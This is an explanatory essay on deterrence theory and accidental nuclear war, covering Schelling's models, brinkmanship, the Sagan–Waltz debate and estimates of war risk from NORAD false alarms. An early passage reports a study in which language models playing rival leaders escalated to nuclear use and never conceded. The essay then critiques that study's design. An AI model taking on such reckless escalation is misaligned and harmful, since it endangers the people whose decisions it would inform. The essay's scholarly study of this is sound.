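Automation could also give leaders a new way to feign recklessness. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Some threats were vague about nuclear use, some were explicit, and some of the explicit ones said that a machine would launch automatically if NATO crossed a line. Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective,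 though Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence somewhat inconsistent. The public also thought automated threats were more likely to cause an accidental launch, but the politicians, who would be the ones deciding, did not.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), rather than people, play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. Both sides chose their moves at the same time. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and 18% of the time once a side had used tactical nuclear weapons. No model made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games and highly aggressive when time was about to run out, although Payne says he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

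The simulation also included accidents, in which the computer replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars came about this way. A critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict, and only at nuclear levels, so the design made that result more likely.

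The 25% figure is not an estimate of how often nuclear threats work. There is no comparison with how often opponents backed down after conventional moves, and the figure comes from 21 games between models that were trying to win and had nothing to lose. It is even weaker evidence of how a frightened person would act. Nor does it show how the same models would behave as advisers, since a model that plays a president recklessly might still give a real president sensible advice, and nobody in these games was there to question the models.

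## Whether stability models allow for error and irrationality

Accidents happened in Payne's simulated crises only because he had written them into the rules. Schelling, who did most to make crisis stability calculable, also included accidents in his work, although critics often complain that the founders of deterrence theory never did. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments that both preferred peace could still frighten each other into war, and his answer allowed for irrational attacks and faulty warning systems.

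### The belief at which striking first pays

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared the two governments to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet downstairs at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may fire in self-defence because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

Some invented losses show when this kind of fear becomes a reason to attack. Suppose a state loses 0 if there is no war, 100 if the enemy strikes first and 90 if it strikes first itself. Let *p* be the chance, in its leaders' judgement, that the enemy will attack if they wait. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100*p*, and striking costs 90 whatever the enemy was planning. Striking pays only if

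100*p* > 90, or *p* > 0.9

Schelling's own rule weighs the two possible mistakes against each other. Striking pays only if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (extra loss from striking when no attack was coming) / (extra loss from waiting when one was)

In the example, mistakenly attacking carries a loss of 90 and mistakenly waiting a loss of 10, so attacking is the better choice only if the probability of an enemy attack is above 0.9.

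If the enemy's missiles stand in the open, and a first strike would destroy enough of them to cut the loss to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, an alarm during a grave crisis raised the chance of a real attack to about 0.67. Leaders who believed that figure would wait if their threshold was 0.9 but attack if it was 0.3, even though about one such alarm in three would be false.

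The danger of a false alarm therefore depends heavily on whether the weapons of the side not receiving it can survive an attack. A government that puts its missiles in submarines protects itself against its opponent's faulty satellites, because the opponent gains little by shooting first. Schelling (1960) pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a state with secure weapons can also take a few minutes to find out what caused an alarm, and that its opponent, knowing this, can be less jumpy too. He suggested that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents and still make accidental war less likely. The bomber crash near Thule eight years later supported the claim about accidents, but the claim about accidental war has not really been tested.

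Both sides need secure forces. Suppose state A has a threshold of 0.3 and an alarm has raised its *p* to 0.67, while state B has a threshold of 0.9 and has seen no sign of an attack. If B concludes that A is about to strike, B's own *p* rises to nearly 1, and B has a reason to attack as well.

Schelling asked whether small fears would build on one another, with each round of "he thinks we think" adding a little to the danger. In his first model, each player had a fixed and publicly known chance of attacking irrationally. Fears did not build up step by step in this model. Instead, rational players either ignored that chance or both chose to attack.

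The danger grew gradually once he let the players be nervous, so that each side's chance of shooting rose with the other's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has a 2% chance of attacking in a panic when it has no reason to fear the other, and adds half of the chance it thinks its opponent will attack. Both chances settle at 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths instead, both settle at 20%, and if each adds the whole, both rise until war is certain.

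A warning system can lead even governments that never panic to attack by mistake. Reducing the chance of missing an attack usually means accepting more false alarms, and in Schelling's model a false alarm leads to a real attack. When a worried government makes its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both end up worse off than if they had agreed to limit sensitivity. If the two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately, and neither valued victory above peace, the best identical arrangement for both would be to have no warning systems. Schelling recognized that such agreements would be hard to enforce. Much depends on how long a leader will wait for better evidence, which an opponent can't inspect.

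### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold applies to a leader who strikes to destroy weapons on the ground. A leader who launches on warning believes the weapons are already in the air. Using the same loss figures, launching after a real attack has begun leaves the state's loss at about 100, while launching after a false alarm causes a loss of 90 that waiting would have avoided. On these figures, launching is never better than waiting, however convincing the alarm, unless the launch would destroy a large enemy reserve.

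The superpowers kept the option of launching on warning anyway, because an attacker who expects it may never attack and because commanders did not want to lose the missiles in their silos. These are reasons to adopt the posture in advance, but following it during an alarm no longer reduces the damage to a leader's own country.

The models also treat the leader as the only decision-maker. When Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo aboard B-59, he was not comparing the Soviet Union's expected losses, and Khrushchev knew nothing about it.

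Schelling wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He wanted governments to think about how to prevent accidents and also about what a frightened leader would do after one. NORAD's false alarms support him, since the faulty chip of June 1980 could not start a war unless somebody acted on the false warning it produced. His point is less reassuring when a submarine captain makes the decision.

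### Threats that leave something to chance

Secure forces on both sides make a first strike pointless, but they also make the threat of one hard to believe. It is difficult to imagine an American president destroying the Soviet Union over Berlin when he knew that American cities would be destroyed in return.

The game theorist Frank Zagare makes this objection in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. Theorists often describe deterrence as a game of Chicken, in which each side can cooperate or attack, and the worst outcome for both is that both attack. Peace is not an equilibrium of that game, because each side would do better by attacking if it expected the other to cooperate. Zagare argues that to explain the long peace, classical theorists have to assume that leaders are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

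Schelling's solution was for a government to threaten to raise the risk of a war nobody chooses, instead of threatening to start one deliberately. The opponent can then end the danger by backing down. He called this a *threat that leaves something to chance*. A passenger who wants the others in a boat to row can't credibly threaten to drown everyone, but he can get their attention by rocking the boat.

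Suppose a disputed city is worth 5 to the challenger and 15 to the defender, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The defender would never choose to lose 100 to save 15. But it could send an armoured column to the city and accept, say, a 10% chance that the clash escalates to nuclear war. The expected loss is then 10 for each side, which is more than the city is worth to the challenger and less than it is worth to the defender. Any risk between 5% and 15% would also put the expected loss between those two values.

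Schelling imagined the purest version as a box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day until the Russians complied, and would start a total war if it landed on the wrong number. The risk in real confrontations is less exact. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, and said nobody standing on it can be quite sure how likely the next step is to make them slip. He used *brinkmanship* to mean deliberately stepping onto that slope.

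If both governments had perfect sensors, perfectly obedient crews and leaders who never panicked, the armoured column would carry no nuclear risk and the challenger could treat it as an ordinary military problem. The threat works because things can go wrong. Making nuclear forces safer therefore removes some of this leverage, which gives a government that depends on it a motive to leave some danger in place. The risk also accumulates over repeated confrontations. Ten confrontations with a 5% risk of war each would carry about a 40% chance of at least one war.

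Schelling did not recommend carelessness. He wrote that governments generally want the chance of accidental war to be as low as possible, but he thought some risk was unavoidable in a crisis. A government's decisions depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and who argues most forcefully, so even its leaders cannot say beforehand exactly what it will do.

The Cuban crisis supports him up to a point. Kennedy and Khrushchev both came to fear losing control and became more careful. But a danger restrains people only if they know about it, and Kennedy did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, so that part of the risk gave neither side any leverage.

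In standard models of brinkmanship, the side willing to run more risk wins, and the balance of military strength hardly matters. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models a challenger that can use more force, but only by raising the risk of losing control. It finds that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the dispute. This fits the restraint India and Pakistan showed during the fighting at Kargil in 1999.

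Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, built a model in which the risk accumulates for as long as a conventional war lasts. The war can end in a conventional victory or, at a steady rate *n*, in a nuclear exchange that nobody intended. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars end by ordinary means, then

chance of a nuclear ending = *n* / (*n* + α / (*w*(1 − *w*)))

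Under the formula, evenly matched wars are the most dangerous because they last longest. With an invented *n* of 0.02 a month and an α of 0.1, a war between equals lasts about 2.4 months on average and has a 4.8% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the war lasts under a month on average and the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to 1.8%.

Schram's results complicate the idea that risk helps the defender, because a higher *n* makes war worse for the challenger but also makes defending less attractive. In the disputed city example, a defender facing a 20% risk would give the city up, because its expected loss of 20 exceeds the city's value of 15. The defender may then need a larger conventional army to convince anyone that it would fight.

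States also have a reason to end wars quickly, with heavy force if necessary. Schram offers this to explain the Soviet repression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. The argument is weakest where it assumes that short wars are safer. Schram leaves open cases where a heavier first blow or hurried decisions raise the risk, and the fighting of May 2025 looks like one of them. It lasted four days, and on the last day India hit an airfield near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

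All of these models treat chance as a dice roll that affects both sides equally. The political scientist McDermott argues that how chance turns into leverage depends on how much risk the people involved tolerate and how well they control their emotions. If she is right, a calm leader can exploit a risk that makes a more anxious opponent give way, and the anxious opponent may also be the more likely of the two to act rashly.

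### Sagan against Waltz

Most of these models treat each government as one player. Sagan objects to that in his debate with Waltz over whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. He points out that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons and have habits and interests of their own. He does not claim that Indian or Pakistani leaders are irrational. In his view, stable deterrence has three requirements that organisations will find difficult to meet: neither side launches a preventive war while it is temporarily ahead, both sides build forces that can survive an attack, and nobody starts a war by accident.

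Sagan argues that military officers tend to favour preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. In his account, they are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable. They prefer the offensive because the attacker chooses when and how to fight, and their training directs their attention away from allies, occupation and domestic politics. Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the US Air Force's Air University, lost his post in 1950 after telling a reporter that he could break up Russia's five atomic bomb sites in a week if given the order. In 1954 the Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, recommended a preventive attack before the Soviet Union developed larger nuclear forces, and Eisenhower refused.

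Sagan's Indian case is more disturbing. In the winter of 1986–87 India held an exercise called Brasstacks in Rajasthan, which borders Pakistan, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan alerted its own forces. The usual explanation is that Pakistan misread a clumsy exercise. Sagan believes that the Indian army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed it to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. His sources are one of Sundarji's senior associates and the memoirs of another general, P. N. Hoon, who wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know of the plan.

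A colleague's memoirs are not ideal evidence of a general's motives. There is better evidence that Gandhi discussed a pre-emptive attack with Sundarji and a few officials in January 1987, and that the targets would have included Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Sundarji said India's cities could be protected but couldn't explain how. A defence ministry adviser argued that there was too much to lose, and his view prevailed.

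Waltz's defenders can cite these cases as support, because in each of them the generals proposed an attack and a cautious leader refused it. That is fair for 1987, when fear of retaliation evidently mattered. It fits Eisenhower less well, because he expected even a successful strike to lead to a long conventional war and leave the United States under a dictatorial government.

The Kargil war was awkward for both sides of the debate. Devin Hagerty, an optimist, had just called it an ironclad law that "nuclear states do not fight wars with each other". India and Pakistan then fought for almost two months. Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line dividing Kashmir, as Waltz would expect. But India's prime minister told Washington that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellites showed tanks and heavy artillery preparing for an attack.

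The argument over fragile forces is about how many weapons are enough. Waltz held that deterrence requires only a few warheads to survive an attack, because no attacker could be sure of destroying all of them. Sagan replies that small arsenals are easier to destroy, but grants that they are also less useful for destroying the other side's weapons, so the net effect is uncertain. Narang and Sagan doubt that China and North Korea feel secure against the United States, or that Pakistan feels secure against India. This matters because a government that expects to lose its weapons may decide to use them first, even if a few would have survived.

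Waltz also thought that the governments least able to keep political control were the least likely to start nuclear programmes. Narang and Sagan find nearly the opposite among personal dictators, who are more likely to want the bomb and to seek it illegally because few people can restrain them. Their weak bureaucracies often fail to build it, though North Korea succeeded.

The accident record supports Sagan on how often things go wrong, but it supports Waltz on the outcome, since no accident has so far led to nuclear war. Krepon noted in Arms Control Wonk that Waltz generally reasoned as if Murphy's law did not exist, yet was sure that missile defences would not work.

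The strongest part of Waltz's case is still his claim that deterrence requires very little rationality, since even a foolish ruler can see what nuclear weapons would do to his country. The claim is most convincing in calm conditions. In a crisis between states with vulnerable forces, the same fear gives leaders a reason to strike first, and the leader whose threshold is 0.3 does so to avoid losing 100. Waltz anticipated this problem by requiring forces that do not depend on firing early, so his claim holds only to the extent that each state succeeds in building them.

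### The dispute of 1989

Waltz and Sagan mostly argued from the same events. A January 1989 symposium in *World Politics* was about whether such events could test the theory at all. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, argued that case studies had not refuted the theory. Their best-known objection was that scholars such as Lebow had mostly studied failures of deterrence, but they also pointed out that researchers had classified the same crisis differently. In 1958 China shelled the island of Quemoy, which Taiwan held with American support. One study counted this as a success for deterrence, another as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not think the crisis was acute enough.

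The theory they defended was fairly modest. Under it, a state will not attack if it expects to do worse by attacking than by leaving things as they are. Its leaders need not calculate this, as long as they act as if they had. The two men disagreed about whether leaders ever make such calculations. They also admitted that the theory was unfinished, and reported a colleague's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" did not exist. They replied that people had been able to trust Newton's laws without fully understanding gravity.

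Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, replied that deterrence theorists need more assumptions than this before they can predict anything. Theorists generally assume that a possible attacker is rational, willing to take risks for gain, free of domestic political pressure, and able to tell whether it is the challenger or the defender. Lebow and Stein thought the historical evidence contradicted these assumptions, since leaders who take risks for gain were fairly rare, and leaders sometimes calculated as the theory describes and then did something else. They concluded that the theories were about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

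One of Lebow and Stein's examples was Egypt's war minister, who estimated in May 1967 that Egyptian forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened to help Israel. They asked whether he was too irrational for the theory to apply to him, or an ordinary minister making the kind of mistake it had failed to predict. If the theory's defenders can choose the answer after the event, no evidence can count against it.

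Fearon (2002) explained part of the disagreement by asking which crises happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a great power is plainly ready to fight for an ally. Of a hundred possible challengers, 95 never try, and the other five are so determined that a further threat will not stop them. If the great power were protecting a distant island instead, fifty of the hundred might make a casual attempt, and forty of those might back down when threatened. A historian who looked only at crises would conclude that threats fail where they are most believable. Deterrence can therefore work well most of the time and still look poor in the case studies, which goes a long way towards reconciling the two sides.

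Neither side, however, had evidence about the kind of failure that false alarms could cause, because both studied governments choosing whether to challenge one another. Better sampling would not have helped, since there is no well-documented case of a head of state deciding what to do about an unresolved nuclear alarm.

In another essay Lebow calls deterrence a seriously flawed strategy "by its very nature" and doubts that reformulating the theory would make it fit the evidence. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* attempts such a reformulation by reworking three standard deterrence games using *prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people actually choose when outcomes are uncertain.

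One of the main findings behind prospect theory is that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. A leader who believes his country is losing ground may therefore take a risk that a simple calculation of expected losses would rule out, which is bad for deterrence. But in the first-strike example, the same bias might make a leader slower to strike than Schelling's rational one, because striking means a certain loss of 90 while waiting is a gamble between 0 and 100. The effect depends on how advisers describe the choice. If a general promised that a first strike had a good chance of saving most of the country, striking would look like the gamble.

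### Counting both kinds of error

Schelling's warning system could make two kinds of mistake, missing a real attack or reporting one that did not exist. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) applies the same distinction to a coalition that owns its weapons jointly and has to vote on retaliation. No such coalition exists, and American nuclear weapons in Europe remain under American control.

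Each member in Aambø's model has one chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and another of doing so when there has been none. An enemy that would gain *B* from an attack that went unpunished, and lose *C* if the coalition retaliated, attacks only if

chance of retaliation < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

The table shows what happens with four members if each votes to retaliate 90% of the time after a real attack and 20% of the time when there has been none. The numbers are invented, and the members make their mistakes independently.

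| Who decides | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the four | 99.99% | 59% |
| Two of the four | 99.6% | 18% |
| Three of the four | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| All four | 65.6% | 0.16% |

If both kinds of error count equally, three votes out of four is the best rule. Aambø's simulations gave similar results. A simple majority was usually the best threshold, and leaving the decision to one member was the worst arrangement.

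But the two errors should not count equally when the weapons are nuclear. If the enemy would gain 10 from an unpunished attack and lose 100 from retaliation, a 9% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Requiring all four votes to launch still leaves about a 66% chance of retaliation and cuts the chance of a mistaken launch to about one in 600. Waltz's idea that deterrence does not take much therefore supports more caution about launching than most nuclear states have shown. The argument is weaker if the enemy is desperate or thinks it can destroy the weapons before anyone votes.

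Aambø says allies' mistakes are highly unlikely to be independent in practice, because allies share intelligence and talk to each other. If all four members were looking at the same faulty satellite picture, requiring four votes would be little safer than requiring one.

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito brought accidental war into formal models in the 1980s. They treated the risk of a calculated attack and the risk of an accident separately, because a change that lowers one may raise the other. Suppose that over a decade a state's risk of suffering a calculated attack is 10% if it has 10 missiles, 1% if it has 100 and 0.1% if it has 1,000, and that each missile adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of accidental war. The combined risk is then about 10% with 10 missiles, 2% with 100 and 10% again with 1,000.

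That calculation assumes a fixed accident rate per missile, which is doubtful. Schelling pointed out that governments can reduce accidents by spending more on communications and control. He also thought that a force too small to survive an attack would make both sides jumpier, so cutting the number of missiles could increase the danger if the remaining ones were vulnerable to attack.

### Where the error rates come from

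Stability models do allow for error, but nearly always as an input. Schelling gave his players a known chance of attacking irrationally. Schram's *n* and the chance of a mistaken vote in Aambø's model play the same role, and none of these numbers comes from the theory itself. Given these numbers, the models are good at showing the direction of a change's effect. They explain why secure forces make a false alarm less dangerous, why more sensitive sensors may not help, and why a small shared risk can coerce an opponent that would not believe a larger threat.

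Stability models are much less useful for estimating how large a danger is. If an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan during a crisis, the threshold rule would give a clear answer on whether to strike first, but only to someone who knew how likely Pakistan's leaders thought an attack was and how much they expected a first strike to save. Nobody outside the leadership would know either number, and the leaders would probably be making them up under pressure.

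## Estimating the chance of war from false alarms

NORAD counted its alarms, and since the 1980s a few researchers have tried to use the counts to estimate the probability of war. They multiply the rate of alarms by the share that officers can't explain before the time to decide runs out, and then by the share of those to which a leader responds by launching. The result is a rate of mistaken launches, but only the alarm rate comes from records.

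### From a count to a probability

The usual assumption is that alarms arrive at random but at a steady average rate, as calls to a small fire station might. If *x* is the average number of alarms a year and *t* is the length of a period in years, then

chance of at least one alarm = 1 − exp(−*xt*)

where exp is the exponential function. Two alarms a year give a 63% chance of at least one in any six months. The average for six months is one alarm, but some half-years have none and others have two or three.

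The share that stay unresolved depends on the decision time, *w*, and on the average time officers take to resolve an alarm, *y*. If most alarms end quickly and a few drag on in the pattern that statisticians call an exponential distribution, then

chance that an alarm is still unresolved = exp(−*w*/*y*)

If the decision time equals the average resolution time, 37% of alarms outlast it. If the decision time is twice as long, 14% do.

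Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days and alarms arrive at a rate of 255 a year, the number of conferences NORAD held on possible threats in 1983, its highest annual count. About 21 alarms would occur during the crisis. If the decision time is three times the average resolution time, about 5% of alarms outlast it, and the chance of at least one unresolved alarm during the crisis is about 65%. If the decision time is six times the average, only one alarm in 400 outlasts it, and the chance falls to about 5%.

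Those two results differ in whether officers with 15 minutes to decide need an average of five minutes or two and a half to explain an alarm. Nobody has measured that average well. Drawing on earlier models, Barrett and colleagues estimate that it is between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. The table applies their range to the same 21 alarms, using the best guesses of American decision times under launch on warning. It shows the chance of at least one unresolved alarm if all 21 are of the type named.

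| Average time to resolve an alarm | Intercontinental missile (20.25 minutes to decide) | Submarine missile (3.25 minutes to decide) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 1 in 30 million | 56% |
| 3.5 minutes | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 6 minutes | 51% | over 99.9% |

The estimate depends less on the number of alarms than on how long they take to resolve. Replacing 255 alarms a year with NORAD's lowest count, 43 in 1977, lowers it from 65% to 16%. Halving the resolution time instead lowers it to 5%.

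The exponential pattern is also a guess. It implies that an alarm that has lasted ten minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they based this assumption on mathematical reasoning more than on data. Marsh pointed out that a real alarm has a time limit. If the warning predicts an impact in ten minutes and officers are still arguing after fifteen, there was probably no launch. But by then the deadline for firing back has also passed, so the time limit protects only a government that is willing to wait.

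The few serious alarms with a known length lasted between five and eight minutes, well within the time a president would have to respond to an intercontinental missile but longer than he would have for one fired from a nearby submarine. For about six minutes in November 1979, warning screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but nobody launched a missile in response or even telephoned the president. An unresolved alarm is therefore unlikely to lead to a launch, at least in calm conditions, and any estimate of the chance of war needs a figure for how often one would.

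### Opposite answers from the same counts

Two studies in the mid-1980s used NORAD's figures and reached very different conclusions about how worried to be. Marsh excluded routine conferences and counted only the six threat assessment conferences held between 1978 and 1980, which she treated as one serious false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, a president who acted on every such alarm would start a war after about a year. She called a year the lower bound, since an alarm would also have to last long enough to convince him.

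Marsh assumed that a mistaken launch under a launch-under-attack policy would require two false alarms on different kinds of sensor, overlapping for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out an order. An intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes, so the second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which means an average wait of about 19,467 years. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by mistake under this policy, provided the alarm rate stayed the same.

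Her result depends almost entirely on the two alarms having unrelated causes. If one serious alarm in a hundred had a cause that misled both satellites and radar, the average wait would fall from 19,467 years to about a hundred. Such causes exist. The alarm of March 1980 involved real missiles fired in a Soviet exercise, and a satellite and a radar could both have reported them correctly while the predicted track was wrong.

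Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated the risk during a crisis, whereas Marsh had assumed peacetime. In their model of the warning and launch sequence, leaders had almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and the paper cited evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced to adopt it. Assuming that posture and using NORAD's data, they estimated a chance of about 50% that a long crisis would produce a false alarm serious enough to trigger a nuclear strike.

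The 50% figure is the chance of a sufficiently serious false alarm during a long crisis between states that have already decided to launch on warning, not the chance of war. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen. If there were one every fifty years and leaders launched in response to half of these alarms, the risk of war would be 0.5% a year. If they launched in response to one in a hundred, it would be 0.01% a year.

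Marsh had already criticised a 1984 model by Sennott and Crissey, two of the three authors. They counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed launch was automatic once an alarm lasted past the point at which missiles had to be used or lost. Her criticism was clearly right for calm periods, when officers closed hundreds of these conferences without anyone senior hearing of them. It is weaker for a crisis. NORAD's rules allowed alarming intelligence to count as a second sensor, so a single unexplained report could have reached the president as a high-confidence warning.

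### The fault tree of 2013

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed model of this kind, for the United States and Russia. They used a *fault tree*, a method engineers use for nuclear power stations. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the events that could lead to it, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and "or" where any one is enough.

The top event in their tree is a launch by either country in response to a mistaken warning. In calm conditions, a false alarm must reach a threat assessment conference, officers must pass it up to a missile attack conference, and a leader must launch. In a crisis, an alarm at an ordinary display conference can also reach the leader if nobody resolves it in time. They assumed that both countries would require two kinds of sensor in calm periods and only one in a crisis.

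Most inputs were ranges, and a computer drew a value from each range 10,000 times to see how the answers spread out. These are the main ones:

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | The Cuban crisis as the only one in 50 years, or as one of three |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban crisis |
| Conferences on a possible threat, per year | 43 to 255 | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
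| Threat assessment conferences, per year | 0 or 2 | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches in response to a false alarm, in calm conditions | 0 to 100%, averaging 33% | The Norwegian rocket |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging 50% | No case |

The result was a mean chance of 0.02 a year, or one in fifty, that one of the two countries would launch by mistake. The median was 0.009, and the 90% range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07. The mean is higher than the median because a few draws combined several values that raise the risk. If leaders would never launch in calm conditions, the mean falls to 0.01 and the median to 0.003, and the range becomes 0.00001 to 0.05. Barrett and colleagues gave the same figures in their preprint and journal article.

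The range is wide enough to support almost any view of the danger. Over fifty years, 0.0002 a year gives about a 1% chance of at least one mistaken launch, and 0.07 a year gives about a 97% chance.

Roughly half of the mean risk comes from crises, although with the average inputs the two countries would spend only about 14 hours a year in one. The other half comes from calm periods, which is more surprising because many analysts had assumed that a leader would not believe a warning received outside a crisis.

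Barrett and colleagues also included nuclear terrorism, because a terrorist bomb in Washington or Moscow could look like the start of an attack. They took the likelihood of such a bomb from a survey of security experts by the US senator Richard Lugar. They thought the survey's design had probably pushed the answers upwards. Even so, the median rate of alarms serious enough to reach a leader was about 0.0006 a year from terrorism, compared with 0.01 a year from ordinary false alarms. They assumed, optimistically, that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis.

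### A launch that has never happened

No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so there is no frequency to measure. Barrett and colleagues used a standard Bayesian method. It begins by treating every possible chance of launch, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, and then adjusts for each occasion on which a leader could have launched and did not. After *n* such occasions, the probability density for the chance *p* is

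*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

and its average is 1/(*n* + 2). With no occasions at all, the average is one half. After one it is a third, and after ten it is one in twelve.

The estimate puts the chance that a leader who received a serious false alarm would start a nuclear war at one third in calm periods and one half in crises. The calm-period figure is based on one occasion, Boris Yeltsin's response to the Norwegian rocket in 1995. No crisis cases were counted, so the crisis figure is a starting assumption and not a finding about leaders. A researcher who instead assumed that leaders would launch one time in a hundred would get a crisis risk fifty times smaller, and the record contains no evidence to settle which assumption is right.

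The method also has the awkward consequence that a less frightening version of 1995 raises the estimate. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase played any part in the rocket incident. If he is right, there are no known occasions when a leader faced the choice to launch in calm conditions either, and the average chance of launch rises from a third to a half. That makes the part of the estimate for calm conditions one and a half times as large. This is statistically correct, because a leader who never faced the choice tells us nothing about how leaders choose, but most people would not expect it.

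Something similar happens one step lower down, where the same formula estimates the chance that officers pass a serious false alarm up to the leader. Here *n* is the number of threat assessment conferences since 1975, the year the model starts. If there had been 30 in 37 years and none had reached a leader, the method would give the next one about a one in 32 chance of doing so. With only 15, the chance would be about one in 17. Halving the number of alarms nearly doubles each one's chance of getting through, so either way the method estimates that roughly one alarm would reach a leader every forty years. Barrett and colleagues noticed this offset themselves. Because of it, better sensors would barely lower the model's estimate of the risk in calm periods.

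They thought some inputs, including the chance of a crisis, were probably too high, but that the total might still be too low because the tree left out many ways for things to go wrong. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

### Old counts and alarms with shared causes

The alarm rates come from seven years of American data that are now more than four decades old. NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s, and outsiders do not know whether the rate has risen or fallen since. Other kinds of failure have continued. On 23 October 2010, for instance, controllers lost contact with 50 American nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

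There are no comparable Russian counts, and Podvig had almost no documents to work from. Barrett and colleagues therefore assumed that Russia had the American alarm rates and, in effect, the American procedure. If Russian leaders would wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, as Podvig thinks the Soviet Union planned to, most of Russia's share of the risk disappears. That share is probably more than half of the total, because Russian decision times are shorter. This seems the most serious objection to the headline figure, although it holds only if frightened leaders would follow the procedure.

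The assumption that alarms arrive independently is also doubtful. A single computer chip caused the false alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. Clustering can make alarms less dangerous, since officers who have just seen a fault will recognise it the next time. But a crisis may bring more alarms just when leaders are readiest to believe them. During the Cuban crisis, the mistaken alarm at Volk Field, the U-2 flight over Siberia and the training tape incident in Florida all happened within a few days. In the earlier example with 21 alarms and a decision time six times the average resolution time, tripling the number of alarms during the crisis would raise the chance of an unresolved alarm from 5% to 14%.

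### Hellman's one per cent

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war without using alarm rates. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts it at about 1% a year, by which he means between a third of a percent and 3%. For a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years, the low end of that range implies a 25% chance of such a war in their lifetime, and the high end 92%.

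Hellman uses the Concorde airliner to argue for studying near misses. Until July 2000 Concorde had never had a fatal crash and appeared to be the safest aircraft in service. But its tyres had failed far more often than those of other airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. Analysts could have estimated the chance of the remaining steps, a fire and then a crash, from the records of other aircraft. Hellman thinks the Cuban crisis and the lesser crises since can be used in the same way, as events that went part of the way to nuclear war.

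The analogy works less well for the last steps because there were many fuel fires on other aircraft, but no nuclear crisis has ended in war. Hellman suggests using war games and the failures of deterrence before 1945 as substitutes. Some of his estimates rest on little evidence. For example, he puts the chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo at around 25%, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it.

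Hellman (2020) reaches the 1% figure by elimination in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. He argues that 10% a year is too high, given how long the world has gone without a nuclear war, and that 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that present policies could run for about a thousand years before one happened. That leaves 1%, to the nearest power of ten. He has informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed with both limits.

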